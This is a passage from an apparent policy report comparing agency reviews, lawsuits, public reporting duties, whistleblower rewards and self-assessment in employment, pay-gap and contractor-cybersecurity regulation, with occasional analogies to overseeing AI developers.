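The most important estimate rests on few workplaces. Only 4.5 per cent of the workplace-years, or about 830, came after a first review in the 1970s. If each of these workplaces contributed 20 to 28 years of data, there were about 30 to 40 of them. Their gains are statistically significant, but a few unusual companies could have changed the size of the estimate considerably.

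Kalev and Dobbin also sampled only surviving workplaces, those that were still filing reports in 1999 and had done so since at least 1992. If reviews or lawsuits helped to drive some employers out of business, or if well-run companies both survived longer and responded better to reviewers, the results would not apply to employers in general. Kalev and Dobbin got similar results from the workplaces with data for the whole period, but those workplaces had also survived.

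The dates of reviews and lawsuits depend on what managers could remember or look up. Managers at 18 per cent of the workplaces that had faced a review could not date the first one, and managers at 32 per cent of those with lawsuits could not date the first lawsuit. Kalev and Dobbin estimated the missing dates from the workplace's industry, age and type. For later reviews and lawsuits, they knew only the total number, so they spaced them evenly up to 2002. The results became slightly stronger when they left out workplaces with estimated dates, so the dating is probably a minor problem, though it makes the figures for repeated reviews and lawsuits rougher than those for first ones.

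Selection is a more serious problem, because nobody assigned reviews at random. OFCCP said it chose contractors with unusually few women and minorities, and such companies might have caught up with others anyway. This is less worrying because the economist Jonathan Leonard had earlier found that officials did not necessarily pick the worst offenders. A new chief executive could also have promoted more women while making changes that provoked a lawsuit. Kalev and Dobbin found no sign that the makeup of management was already shifting two or three years before the first lawsuit.

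Their analysis may understate the effect of reviews because it held constant whether a workplace had an affirmative action plan, formal hiring rules and diversity programmes. If a review led a company to adopt such a programme, any resulting gain appears as an effect of the programme, not the review. It also means they did not directly observe reviewers changing routines, as their theory proposes, but inferred it from how long the gains lasted.

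Finally, the share of women and black people in management is an imperfect measure of compliance with the law. An employer could stop discriminating and still have few black managers because it was not hiring, or it could meet its targets by giving existing staff management titles. Kalev and Dobbin dropped cases with unusually large jumps, which retitling might explain, and the results held. Their measure also records who held the jobs, so it is less likely than a count of written plans to reflect compliance only on paper.

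### Why reviews became weaker in the 1980s

President Ronald Reagan's administration carried out more reviews with about half the staff, so each review received less than half as much staff time as before. Figures that Kalev and Dobbin collected show that officials also became less willing to impose consequences.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Violations that led to a conciliation agreement | 49% (1980) | 33% (1985) |
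| People receiving back pay | 4,336 (1980) | 499 (1986) |
| Contractors debarred | 13 (1977–1980) | 4 (1981–1985) |

OFCCP's enforcement had not become stricter, although anyone who judged it by the number of reviews would have thought so. A government could make the same mistake if it judged an agency by how many AI developers it had inspected.

The expected-penalty model explains part of the decline. More reviews raised the chance that officials would examine an employer, but officials became less likely to act afterward, and the likely penalty fell. Kalev and Dobbin cite a survey of companies in which the severity of punishment influenced managers more than the certainty of detection.

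Changed routines explain better than fear of punishment why employers reviewed in the 1970s kept their gains during the 1980s, when they had much less to fear. A 1970s reviewer was more likely to ask for specific changes to hiring and promotion, and the company could keep following the new procedures without fearing punishment. A quick document check in the 1980s was less likely to produce such changes.

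Another possible explanation is that employers first reviewed in the 1980s or 1990s had fewer faults to correct, or were better at resisting change, than those reviewed earlier. Comparing each workplace with itself over time does not rule this out, because no workplace had its first review in two different decades. The collapse in sanctions makes weaker enforcement the more likely explanation, but the data cannot fully separate the two.

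Rebuilding the agency was difficult. President Bill Clinton's administration strengthened sanctions and debarred seven contractors in three years, but OFCCP had only 835 staff in 1996, down from 1,700 in 1978. First reviews in the 1990s had no significant effect on any of the three groups.

### Contractors and the goals they missed

Kalev and Dobbin summarise an earlier study of contractors by Leonard. Between 1974 and 1980, black men's share of jobs rose from 5.8 to 6.7 per cent at contractors and from 5.3 to 5.9 per cent at other firms. Black women's share rose from 3 to 4.5 per cent at contractors and from 4.7 to 5.9 per cent at other firms. Each group's share rose about 0.3 percentage points more at contractors than at other firms. Among contractors, reviews increased black men's employment by a further 7.9 per cent and black women's by 6.1 per cent. The contractors' advantage disappeared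 in the early and mid-1980s, which fits the decline that Kalev and Dobbin found.

White women made the largest gains in Kalev and Dobbin's study, but Leonard found only negligible effects on them. Both results could be right, because Leonard looked mostly at employment as a whole, while Kalev and Dobbin looked at management. Still, the large effect on white women has less support from other research than the effect on black men.

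Leonard also compared the parts of the contractor programme and found that only the numerical goals employers set significantly predicted growth in the employment of women or minorities, although employers almost never met them. For example, a company might promise to raise the black share of its workforce by two percentage points and manage half a point, while a similar company with no goal made no change. A pass-or-fail compliance score would give both companies zero. A goal can change what a company does even if the company misses it, and the same may be true of an AI developer's safety targets.

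Miller offers the best evidence that such changes outlast the duty that caused them. He used reports from 1978 to 2004 to follow workplaces as their companies gained and lost federal contracts. The black share of a workplace's employees rose by an average of 0.8 percentage points in the five years after it first came under the order. The share rose by another 0.8 points in the five years after the company stopped being a contractor, even though the order no longer applied.

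The black share rose just as much at former contractors that never won another contract as at those that did, so the hope of winning one probably doesn't explain the increase. Miller suggests that the order led employers to invest in better ways of choosing staff, such as training personnel specialists, developing job tests and building links with schools and employment agencies. Once a company has paid for a good test, it has no reason to stop using it. He could not rule out other explanations, such as employers learning that they had been wrong about black applicants.

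This persistence also means that many earlier studies underestimated the order's effect, because they compared current contractors with all other firms. Suppose current contractors have gained 1.6 points, and half of the other firms are former contractors that kept the same gain. The other firms have then gained 0.8 points on average, so the comparison shows an effect of 0.8 points instead of the true 1.6.

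Results for this century are much less encouraging. *Is Affirmative Action in Employment Still Effective in the 21st Century?* (Amano-Patiño, Aramburu and Contractor, 2022) linked contracts and OFCCP audits to the employment records of workers in 19 states between 2000 and 2014. It found that becoming a contractor, having to write an affirmative action plan and being audited had no significant effect on the minority share of employees. The estimates are precise enough to rule out all but tiny effects. An audit raised the minority share by at most about 0.4 per cent of its existing level, for example from 30 to 30.1 per cent.

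Amano-Patiño and colleagues found that the order had no effect even at firms that fell well short of its standard, which counts against the explanation that employers had already met it. They blame poor compliance and weak enforcement, and note that OFCCP's staff shrank by 28 per cent between 2001 and 2010. The paper is an unfinished draft, and its result on audits assumes that firms could not predict who would be audited, but it agrees with Kalev and Dobbin's finding for the 1990s. The case that reviews work better than lawsuits therefore rests largely on the reviews of the 1970s, when OFCCP and its predecessors had enough staff to examine firms closely and were willing to punish them.

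### Why some lawsuits backfire and others last

Lawsuits did not always help the people they were meant to protect. In Kalev and Dobbin's period-by-period analysis, workplaces first sued in the 1980s had about 7 per cent lower odds of employing black women as managers in the 1990s, and about 11 per cent lower odds for black men. Each lawsuit also had its usual small positive effect, but it took about five lawsuits to offset the loss for black men.

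The law professors John Donohue and Peter Siegelman had suggested one reason in 1991. In their account, discrimination lawsuits were rare but effective in the 1970s, when they ended the most blatant practices. By the 1980s lawsuits were more common but did less, partly because the worst practices had gone. The typical complaint had also shifted from hiring to firing, which can turn the threat of a lawsuit from a reason to hire black applicants into a reason to reject them. Suppose that a rejected black applicant has a one in 1,000 chance of suing, that a black employee has a one in 100 chance of suing over a later dismissal, and that either case would cost the employer $100,000. The expected legal cost is $100 for rejecting the applicant and $1,000 for hiring the same person, so an employer that cared only about legal costs would reject the applicant.

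The sociologist Sheryl Skaggs's study of supermarkets between 1983 and 1998 supports the same conclusion, according to Kalev and Dobbin. After a lawsuit, supermarkets in federal court districts with more progressive judges promoted more women and Latinos into management, but not more African Americans. Competing supermarkets also promoted more women, so a lawsuit could influence companies that had not been sued. Lawsuits had little effect in other districts. But once a case ended in a settlement or an award, women's share of management fell at the supermarkets that had been sued, and the shares of both women and African Americans fell at their competitors. Employers may have been retaliating, or they may have relaxed once the case was over.

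Companies can also treat a lawsuit as a legal problem to get rid of. Kalev and Dobbin cite a study of employers that had faced repeated discrimination lawsuits without changing their practices. Their leaders often defended the existing procedures, called the complaint an isolated case, or concentrated on defeating the lawsuit.

Yet a court can change an employer's routines by ordering it to change them. Miller and Segal (a different Miller; *Does Temporary Affirmative Action Produce Persistent Effects?*, 2012) studied discrimination lawsuits against American law enforcement agencies. Some of these cases led to externally imposed affirmative action, including hiring quotas set by federal courts. Black employment rose by 4.5 to 6.2 percentage points relative to the national trend. Growth slowed after the affirmative action ended, but the agencies kept their gains for the next fifteen years.

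Those gains were larger than those Miller found among contractors and as durable as those from the 1970s reviews. Whether an agency or a court is involved may therefore matter less than what it requires of the employer. An ordinary settlement pays one worker without changing the hiring process, while a conciliation agreement or a court-ordered hiring plan changes how the employer fills later vacancies. But private companies might respond less than police forces, which are public bodies and cannot move or close down to escape an order.

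### The case for and against private enforcement

Supporters of private lawsuits can point to their stability. Kalev and Dobbin found that the effect of reviews fell sharply when a new president changed the agency's priorities, while the effect of lawsuits persisted, because a president cannot replace all the judges at once. Lawsuits also do not depend on an enforcement budget. Archer and Schottenfeld (2026), in *Civil Rights Administration*, calculate that the EEOC's funding stayed the same in real terms between 2000 and 2024 while its staff fell by over 20 per cent.

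A second argument is that agencies can misuse their power. An agency that can cut off an organisation's federal money can punish discrimination more severely than any private plaintiff, but it can also use that threat for other ends. Archer and Schottenfeld argue that the second Trump administration has done this, pressing universities on a narrow set of issues while handling fewer ordinary complaints. In March 2025, for example, the administration cancelled about $400 million in grants and contracts with Columbia University. Archer and Schottenfeld would leave cases that depend on such power mainly to courts and civil rights organisations, which are now strong enough to challenge widespread violations.

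The main weakness of private enforcement is that it needs a victim to notice the violation and act on it, and most victims do not act. According to research that Kalev and Dobbin cite, fewer than 1 per cent of African Americans who felt they had suffered discrimination filed a complaint with the EEOC. In the expected-penalty model, this makes the probability of punishment tiny before a court has looked at any evidence. A compliance review avoids this problem because the agency chooses which employers to examine.

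Cost is another obstacle to suing. The employer holds most of the evidence, and expert analysis alone cost about $1 million in one discrimination class action that Archer and Schottenfeld mention. One in five plaintiffs in employment cases has no lawyer at some point, and these plaintiffs are almost three times as likely to have their cases dismissed. An EEOC complaint, by contrast, is free, and the agency has its own investigators and can demand an employer's records.

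Archer and Schottenfeld consider this help with costs, which they call a subsidy, the most indispensable thing agencies do. In fiscal year 2024, federal agencies received more than 110,000 civil rights complaints, compared with about 46,000 new civil rights cases in the federal courts. Many of those complaints would probably never have reached a court. Archer and Schottenfeld also value agencies' freedom to try new interpretations of the law, which courts can later accept or reject.

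The subsidy is smaller in practice than the number of complaints suggests. Understaffed agencies prioritize cases that affect many people, and other cases wait months or years. The EEOC received 88,531 charges in 2024 and settled 8,543 through mediation. Archer and Schottenfeld admit that little is known about how agencies treat the rest. Their argument covers complaints but not reviews of contractors, so it does not settle whether an agency should inspect employers that nobody has complained about.

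Kalev and Dobbin's evidence supports using both agency reviews and lawsuits. Reviews can find violations that no victim reports, and thorough reviews can change how an organisation works. Lawsuits keep some pressure on employers when the agency is weak. The case for inspection is probably stronger for AI than for employment, because a person harmed by a stolen or misused model may never learn which company's safeguards failed. A reviewer could ask who at a developer has the authority to delay a release, and whether anyone has ever used it. If reviews stopped, private lawsuits would be a weaker substitute than in employment, and California's AI law leaves enforcement of developers' safety duties to the state's attorney general rather than to people harmed by a breach.

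### The end of Executive Order 11246

On 21 January 2025, President Trump revoked Executive Order 11246 with Executive Order 14173. The new order required OFCCP to immediately stop holding contractors responsible for affirmative action, and allowed contractors to follow the old rules for another 90 days. The reviews, which had existed for more than 59 years, lost their legal basis without a vote in Congress or a court decision.

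The contractor programme was vulnerable because it rested on an executive order, which a later president could revoke. OFCCP's separate duties to protect disabled workers and veterans came from Acts of Congress, and the new order left them in place. Title VII is also an Act of Congress, so workers could still sue.

Earlier opponents had used other methods. In 1945, Congress ended President Franklin Roosevelt's wartime order on equal employment by refusing to fund it, as Rose recounts. Reagan's officials proposed cutting the number of companies that had to write affirmative action plans from about 16,800 to 4,100, and his cabinet debated removing the requirement for numerical goals. Both ideas failed, but his administration weakened the programme by reducing staff and sanctions.

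An Act of Congress protects an agency from sudden abolition but not from this slower decline. The EEOC expected to lose another fifth of its workforce in 2026, according to Archer and Schottenfeld. Private enforcement can shrink too, though usually through court rulings over many years. In 2001 the Supreme Court ruled that private plaintiffs could not sue under Title VI over policies that unintentionally harm one racial group more than others. That left such cases to federal agencies, and in April 2025 Trump ordered the agencies to stop, as far as possible, pursuing them.

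If Kalev and Dobbin, and Miller, are right about routines, some employers that changed their hiring under the order will keep those changes now that the order is gone. But the 1980s are an imperfect guide, because Reagan's officials mostly just stopped pushing employers, whereas the Justice Department in 2025 warned organisations that receive federal money that some diversity programmes may be illegal. Employers may now see legal risk in practices they adopted to satisfy federal reviewers.

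## What reporting duties and whistleblowers add

Even in a busy year, OFCCP reviewed only about 1 per cent of the workplaces under its order, so its choice of workplaces mattered a great deal. A reporting duty gives an agency figures it can use to decide which firms to inspect. It can also change conduct without an inspection. If the figures are public, customers, staff and journalists can compare firms. Managers who have to produce a figure may also start to look at something they had ignored.

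### Choosing whom to inspect

Kalev and Dobbin took their yearly workforce counts from the EEO-1, a form that large employers have filed with the EEOC since 1966. The form helped enforcement by showing officials which employers' figures stood out. It could not expose employers to public embarrassment, because Title VII barred EEOC staff from publishing an individual employer's figures.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 workplaces discriminate and an agency can review 50. If it picks at random, it will find about five offenders. Now suppose the reports flag 150 workplaces as unusual, and 60 of the 100 offenders are among them. If the agency picks its 50 reviews from the flagged group, the same staff will find about 20 offenders. But the other 40 offenders will no longer risk a review, so the agency would be wise to keep some reviews random.

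This only works if the agency uses the reports. Leonard found that OFCCP did not always pick the worst offenders, which suggests that it did not fully use the reports. The form may have been part of the problem, because it did not show who had applied for a job or who lived nearby.

Contractors rarely met their hiring goals, but the goals still predicted later hiring. Leonard calls the goals inflated in *What Promises Are Worth*, but if most companies exaggerate by a similar amount, an official can still use their promises to rank them. The ranking would be wrong if the worst companies exaggerated most.

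### Publishing the pay gap

Every year since 2018, British firms with at least 250 employees have had to publish the gap between men's and women's average pay, the gap in their bonuses, and the share of women in each quarter of the pay scale. About 10,500 firms post these figures on their own websites and on a single government site. A firm that fails to publish risks a court order and an unlimited fine, but the rule sets no penalty for a large gap.

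Blundell, Duchini and colleagues (2024), in *Pay Transparency and Gender Equality*, compared employees of firms just above the reporting threshold (up to 300 staff) with employees of firms just below it (at least 200). They followed both groups from 2013 to 2021 and sorted the firms by their size in 2015, before the government began consulting on the rule, so a firm that shrank to avoid reporting stayed in its original group.

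The pay gap fell by 19 per cent at the larger firms relative to the smaller ones, or about 50 pence an hour from a starting gap of £2.60. Almost all of the drop came from men's pay, which fell 2.9 per cent behind that of men at the smaller firms. Men at the larger firms received smaller increases in bonuses and fewer promotions.

The published reports alone would not have shown this. Firms reported a median gap of 12 per cent in the first year and between 12 and 13 per cent afterwards. Blundell and colleagues followed the same workers in the same firms, whereas a firm's published figure also changes when people join or leave. A reporting duty can therefore work even if the reported number does not change, and the number can also improve for reasons unrelated to the duty.

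There is some evidence, which Blundell and colleagues call suggestive, that publicity mattered. Firms with larger pay gaps did worse in surveys of their reputation among women and among employees. Firms that had spent more on advertising before the rule, and so probably cared more about their public image, seemed to reduce their gaps most. The rule also made many firms calculate their pay gap for the first time. In a survey of 855 employers before the rule took effect, only a third had ever done so, and 3 per cent had published the figure.

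Denmark and Austria tried reporting without publicity, with different results.

| Country | Firms covered | Who saw the figures | Effect on the pay gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 250 or more employees, from 2018 | Everyone | Down 19% |
| Denmark | 35 or more employees, from 2007 | Employees, through their representatives | Down about 2 percentage points, or 13% |
| Austria | Over 1,000 employees from 2011, over 150 by 2014 | Employees, who could not share them outside the firm | None found |

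In *Do Firms Respond to Gender Pay Gap Transparency?*, Bennedsen, Simintzi and colleagues (2019) compared Danish firms that had 35 to 50 employees with those that had 20 to 34. Men's wages grew 1.7 percentage points more slowly at the larger firms, while women's wages did not change significantly. The larger firms also hired and promoted more women. Their average wage fell, but their profits did not rise, perhaps because staff became less productive.

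Two details make it doubtful that the reports themselves caused all of this. Men's wages at the larger firms had already dropped in 2006, the year parliament passed the law, but the law took effect only in January 2007. A firm also had to compile statistics only for occupations in which it employed at least ten men and ten women. In a firm of 35 people, at least 20 would have had to do the same kind of job, so many of the study's covered firms may have had nothing to report. Some managers may have reacted to the government's intentions instead. Bennedsen and colleagues note that the law could have led firms to expect stricter rules later.

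The Austrian rule looked stricter because firms had to break down pay by occupation, could not choose their own categories, and faced fines if they produced no report. Surveys of employee representatives found that nearly all firms complied. Yet *Does Pay Transparency Affect the Gender Wage Gap?* (Gulyas, Seitz and Sinha, 2021) found no effect on men's or women's wages, and its estimate is precise enough to rule out a narrowing of the gender wage gap by more than 0.4 percentage points. Workers at the covered firms became less likely to leave, perhaps because the reports reassured them.

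Gulyas and colleagues suggest that secrecy weakened the Austrian rule, because women could not use the reports to look for a fairer employer. Secrecy can't be the whole explanation, since Denmark did not require the figures to be public either. The rule may also have been weaker because Austrian reports left out managers. In Britain, part of the effect came through promotions and bonuses, which probably matter most in senior jobs.

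None of the three studies found that reporting raised women's wages significantly. In Britain and Denmark the pay gap narrowed because men earned less, which met the stated target but probably disappointed many of the rule's supporters. Reporting rules for AI companies carry the same risk, because a company will try to improve the number it has to publish and may find an easier way to do so than the one officials intended.

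### New York's audits of hiring software

Reporting worked much less well in New York City, where the rule left more to the employer. Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, covers software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. An employer that uses such software must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, post a summary of the results on its website, and tell applicants that it uses the software.

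The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and races. If it selects 60 of 200 men (30 per cent) and 45 of 200 women (22.5 per cent), the women's impact ratio is 22.5 divided by 30, or 0.75. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of possible discrimination, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 requires employers to publish the ratio but sets no minimum.

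The law applies only if the tool "substantially assists" or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. For example, the law covers an employer that bases 40 per cent of its decision on the tool's score, 30 per cent on an interview and 30 per cent on references. If the employer swapped the weights of the score and the interview, the law would not cover its use of the same tool. Only the employer knows these weights, so in practice each employer decides for itself whether it is covered, and the law gives outsiders no formal way to challenge that decision.

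For *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) had 155 students look for employers' audit reports and notices to applicants in the autumn of 2023, as a job seeker would. The students spent up to half an hour on each of 391 employers. They and the researchers found 18 audit reports (5 per cent) and 13 notices (3 per cent), and only 11 employers had posted both. The rates were almost the same among the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York at the time. The sample came mostly from firms that hire Cornell University graduates, so the results are weak evidence about warehouses or restaurants. The students did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers sent only to applicants.

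The rate of lawbreaking can't be calculated from these figures. An employer with no audit on its website may be breaking the law, may not use such software, or may use it in a way that falls outside the definition. The researchers call this "null compliance" because outsiders can count the employers that comply but cannot tell which of the rest should have. When they wrote to the employers, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. One said it used such tools elsewhere but had stopped using them for jobs in New York. That is a real effect of the law, but it did not make any tool fairer.

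Employers also had a good reason to stay silent. The largest fine is $1,500 a day for each violation, or $547,500 over a year. If the chance of a fine is 1 per cent, the expected penalty for one violation is about $5,500 a year. Publishing a ratio of 0.7 could give rejected applicants evidence for a discrimination lawsuit that costs millions, so a careful lawyer might well advise against posting the audit.

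The published results fit this explanation. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the audits that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, the threshold for the four-fifths rule. Yet auditors interviewed for a companion study thought that many tools on the market, perhaps most, would fail that rule. Several auditors said that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. One employer posted a report with ratios below 0.8 for two groups, then took it down before the students began their search.

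More audits appeared later, but not many. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, searched for hundreds of hours and had found 116 audits in 44 reports by November 2024. These audits covered about 2 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue. The city kept no central collection, and some employers overwrote the previous year's audit when they posted the new one.

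Gerchick and colleagues also found that a good result could depend on missing data. Suppose a tool passes 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, so the ratio of women's pass rate to men's is a comfortable 0.9. Another 50 applicants do not state their sex, and the tool passes ten of them. If all 50 are women, the tool has passed 55 of 150 women, or 37 per cent, and the true ratio is 0.73. The assumption is extreme, but the published audits often do not give readers enough information to rule out a similar imbalance in the missing data.

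### What the city missed

New York's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces Local Law 144 mainly by responding to complaints. This approach fits the law poorly because applicants rarely know that software rejected them or how much weight the employer gave it. Applicants also cannot sue under the law. Wright and colleagues knew of no complaints to the department when they published their study.

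In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the department's first two years of enforcement. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises it. The Comptroller's staff called the city's 311 helpline with test complaints, and 75 per cent of the calls never reached the department. A low number of complaints was therefore poor evidence that employers were complying.

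The department had also examined the published bias audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential problems when they reviewed the same companies. The department might have rejected these after a full investigation, but the gap is too large to attribute to strictness alone. The department did not use its own workbook for such checks or consult the city's technology office, though it could have done both. It has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including handling complaints better and, where appropriate, asking employers to demonstrate their tools.

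Even the Comptroller's figure leaves out employers that posted no audit. In Britain, every firm with 250 or more employees must report to one website, so officials can compare a list of firms with the reports filed and write to firms that haven't reported. By 2020 the regulator considered that every covered firm had complied. New York's officials had no list of employers that used the software and no legal power to look for one.

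### Paying insiders to sue

Someone inside the company often does know what an agency cannot see from a report. The False Claims Act tries to make it worth that person's while to speak. Congress passed it in 1863, after suppliers had cheated the Union army during the Civil War, and strengthened it in 1986. Whoever knowingly makes a false claim for federal money owes the government up to three times its loss, plus a penalty for each claim. A private person can bring the case on the government's behalf:

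1. The insider files the lawsuit in secret and gives the evidence to the Justice Department. The company does not learn of it at this stage.
2. The department investigates, sometimes for years, and decides whether to take over the case.
3. If the department takes over and the case succeeds, the insider normally receives 15 to 25 per cent of the money. If it declines, the insider can continue alone and keep 25 to 30 per cent.

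The Act also entitles an employee whom the company fires for this to get the job back, with double the lost pay.

A hospital that overcharges the government by $10 million could owe $30 million, and a 20 per cent share would bring the insider $6 million. If the insider gives the case a 30 per cent chance of success, the expected reward is $1.8 million. That exceeds the $1 million in future earnings the insider might expect to lose by speaking up, so suing makes sense. If the hospital had overcharged by only $1 million, the expected reward would be $180,000, and an insider who cared only about money would stay quiet. The reward therefore works best when the fraud is large and the amount lost is clear.

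Insiders filed 979 of these lawsuits in the 2024 fiscal year, according to the Justice Department, and such suits accounted for about $2.4 billion of the $2.9 billion it recovered under the Act. The lawsuits may save much more by deterring fraud than they recover. In *Can Whistleblowers Root Out Public Expenditure Fraud?*, the economist Jetson Leder-Luis examined several successful Medicare fraud lawsuits, comparing Medicare's spending on the disputed kind of claim with its spending on similar care that was not in dispute. He estimated that cases which recovered about $1.9 billion had saved Medicare more than $18 billion by discouraging the same kind of billing. He chose successful cases, though, and the Justice Department declines to join most of the lawsuits that insiders file, so the average lawsuit surely saves far less.

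The Act covers false claims for government money, so an AI developer that skips a promised safety test is probably not liable under it unless the promise was part of a federal contract. The Justice Department has used the Act on this basis against defence contractors that overstated their cybersecurity.

### Who uncovers misconduct

Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales, in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), traced who first exposed 216 alleged frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. No single group came close to exposing most of them. Employees exposed 17 per cent of the cases that outsiders or staff brought to light, more than auditors (10 per cent) or the Securities and Exchange Commission, the main financial regulator (7 per cent). Journalists and industry-specific regulators exposed about 13 per cent each.

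Financial rewards seem to have encouraged employees to expose fraud. In health care, where the government pays many of the bills and insiders can sue for a reward under the False Claims Act, employees exposed 41 per cent of the frauds, compared with 14 per cent in other industries. Health care differs from other industries in many ways, so the reward may not explain the whole gap. In 82 per cent of the cases with a named employee, the person said that they had been fired, had left under pressure or had lost responsibilities as a result of speaking up.

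Insiders played a bigger role in the 1,921 cases covered by a 2024 report from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body. Tips uncovered 43 per cent of the frauds and external auditors 3 per cent. About half of the tips came from employees. In most of the cases, staff had defrauded their own employer, so colleagues could report the fraud without accusing the company itself. Reporting is harder for an employee who thinks the company's leaders are breaking a promise, so the lower figure of 17 per cent is probably the better guide to AI developers.

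Both counts include only detected frauds. They also leave out any that auditors prevented, since a finance director who expects an audit may never falsify the accounts. The counts therefore don't show that insiders can replace auditors or inspectors. But insiders do see things that leave no trace in a document, as when OpenAI reportedly squeezed its tests of GPT-4o into a week. Some AI laws now protect employees who report such things and require companies to report serious incidents themselves.

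### When a report is enough

British firms narrowed their pay gaps even though no official could punish them for a large one. This was possible because it was clear which firms had to report, they all calculated the figures the same way, and staff and newspapers understood the results. Publishing a bad figure was embarrassing, but it was less risky than hiding it. In New York nearly all of these conditions were missing, and the employers with the worst results had the most to gain from not publishing them.

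The British approach would suit some facts about AI companies, such as the number of days between a model's release and its safety report. Anyone can count those days, and a public table of the delays might well shorten them. The approach suits the results of tests for dangerous capabilities poorly. Each developer designs its own tests, so the results are hard to compare, and a developer that looks harder will find more problems and appear more dangerous than a careless rival. Reports of these results need a reader with the expertise to question them and the authority to inspect the evidence behind them. That reader must also check the reports carefully, which New York's officials did not do with the published audits they had.

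The White House accord does not require companies to publish audits and puts no agency in charge, so it does not ensure that anyone outside the companies reads them. The audits may still make directors look at risks they had ignored. Austria's pay reports had a wider audience, since every employee could read them, but they did not change wages.

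## How self-assessment compares with outside measurement

Model cards, bias audits that employers choose to post and reviews by board committees all depend on an organisation's own account of what it does. To test how reliable these accounts are, researchers need cases in which the organisation and an outsider assessed the same requirement. Such cases are uncommon because outsiders seldom repeat a check that an organisation says it has already made. Some of the clearest come from American defence contractors, who score their own cybersecurity, which the government sometimes scores again.

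### Defence contractors' cybersecurity scores

About 200,000 companies supply the US military, according to *Defense Contractor Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. Many hold sensitive but unclassified information and must meet 110 security requirements to protect it. A contractor starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each unmet requirement, depending on its importance, down to a minimum of −203. The contractor then enters its score in a government database. Under the Department of Defense's *NIST SP 800-171 DoD Assessment Methodology* (2020), every such score has a confidence level of "Low" because the contractor generated it.

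For years hardly anyone checked these companies. In 2019 the DoD Office of Inspector General, the Pentagon's internal watchdog, picked 26 of the 12,075 contractors with contracts worth at least $1 million and assessed the security of nine. The auditors found that contractors did not consistently use basic protections such as multifactor authentication, and that the armed services had no process for verifying whether they did, according to Inside Defense. The auditors did not use a statistical sample, so their findings can't be used to estimate a failure rate for contractors in general.

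John Ellis, director of the Pentagon's own assessment centre, said that three-quarters of the 220 contractors his experts had assessed over three years had failed to put baseline controls in place, according to Synack's *Thousands of Pentagon contractors could buckle under cybersecurity push*. In a survey of contractors commissioned by the security firm CyberSheath, 81 per cent said their self-assessments showed compliance, ExecutiveGov reported. That is 56 percentage points higher than the 25 per cent that the Pentagon's experts found had baseline controls in place, but the survey and the assessments covered different companies, so some of the gap may reflect differences between the two groups.

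Honest mistakes could also explain much of the gap, because a contractor must meet all 110 requirements to comply fully. Suppose a company marks every requirement as met, and each judgement has a 99 per cent chance of being right. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 110 are right is about 33 per cent. About two-thirds of such companies would fail an outside assessment, most of them over one or two requirements.

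Some contractors also seem to use "compliant" loosely. If 81 per cent of a group scored 110, its average would be at least about 50, even if everyone else scored −203. Yet the average self-assessed score in CyberSheath's surveys was −25 in 2022, −15 in 2023 and −12 in 2024, according to MeriTalk.

In the worst individual cases, contractors' own scores were more than 200 points higher than outside assessments. LOGZONE, an Alabama company with two Navy contracts, gave itself a perfect 110, and the government's assessors gave it −170. Kiteworks' *273 DIB Contractors Reveal CMMC 2.0 Readiness Gaps* reports that the company paid $507,144 in June 2026 to settle a False Claims Act case. SaltyCloud's *NIST 800-171 Assessment* reports that another contractor, MORSECORP, agreed to pay $4.6 million in March 2025. According to the Justice Department's announcement of that settlement, MORSECORP reported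 a score of 104 in January 2021. A consultant told it in July 2022 that the true figure was −142, but it did not correct its reported score until June 2023, after it had received a subpoena. Prosecutors pursue the most glaring discrepancies, so these two cases don't show how inaccurate self-assessments usually are.

The Pentagon responded to the 2019 audit by creating a certification programme, the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC). From 10 November 2026, many contractors with sensitive defence information would have needed an assessment by an accredited outside organisation every three years. On 13 July 2026 the department, now called the Department of War, suspended that phase of the programme. Its *About CMMC* says it will rely on self-assessments and "select government-led assessments" while it reviews the programme. The department gave cost as its reason for the suspension,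 according to Cybersecurity Dive. GAO notes that earlier estimates ranged from $4,042 to $117,768 per assessment, depending on the type, and that small businesses make up about three-quarters of the contractors.

The suspension makes the latest self-assessments hard to interpret. In CyberSheath's 2026 survey, the average score jumped to +51, while the share of contractors highly confident in their self-assessments fell from 94 per cent in 2024 to 65 per cent. Only 1 per cent called themselves fully ready for an assessment. Companies may have improved their security and also looked harder for faults as the deadline approached. They may equally have scored themselves more generously, which would explain why fewer of them trust the results. Outside assessments of the same companies would help to show which explanation is right.

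### Clean hands in kitchens and hospitals

Food safety offers a simpler test, because an observer can watch whether someone washes their hands. For *Food Service Workers' Self-Reported Food Preparation Practices* (2005), Laura Green and colleagues interviewed 486 US food service workers by telephone. About 77 per cent said they always washed their hands between touching raw meat and ready-to-eat food. For *Food Worker Hand Washing Practices* (2006), Green and colleagues watched 321 restaurant workers, who tried to wash their hands on 32 per cent of the occasions that called for it and did so properly, with soap, on 27 per cent. The studies covered different workers, and the observers counted many kinds of task, so the survey and observation figures do not measure exactly the same thing.

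Studies have compared health workers' estimates of their own conduct with what they actually did. In *Teaching Hospital Medical Staff to Handwash* (1996), James Tibballs asked doctors at an Australian hospital how often they washed their hands before touching a patient. Their average estimate was 73 per cent, but observers recorded 9 per cent. *Evidence of Self-Report Bias in Assessing Adherence to Guidelines* (1999), by Adams and colleagues, reviewed ten studies that measured whether clinicians followed medical guidelines both by asking them and by an objective method, such as checking records. The clinicians' own figure was higher than the objective one in 87 per cent of 37 comparisons, and the median overestimate was 27 percentage points.

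| Requirement | Own judgement | Outside measurement | Gap | Same people or firms? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
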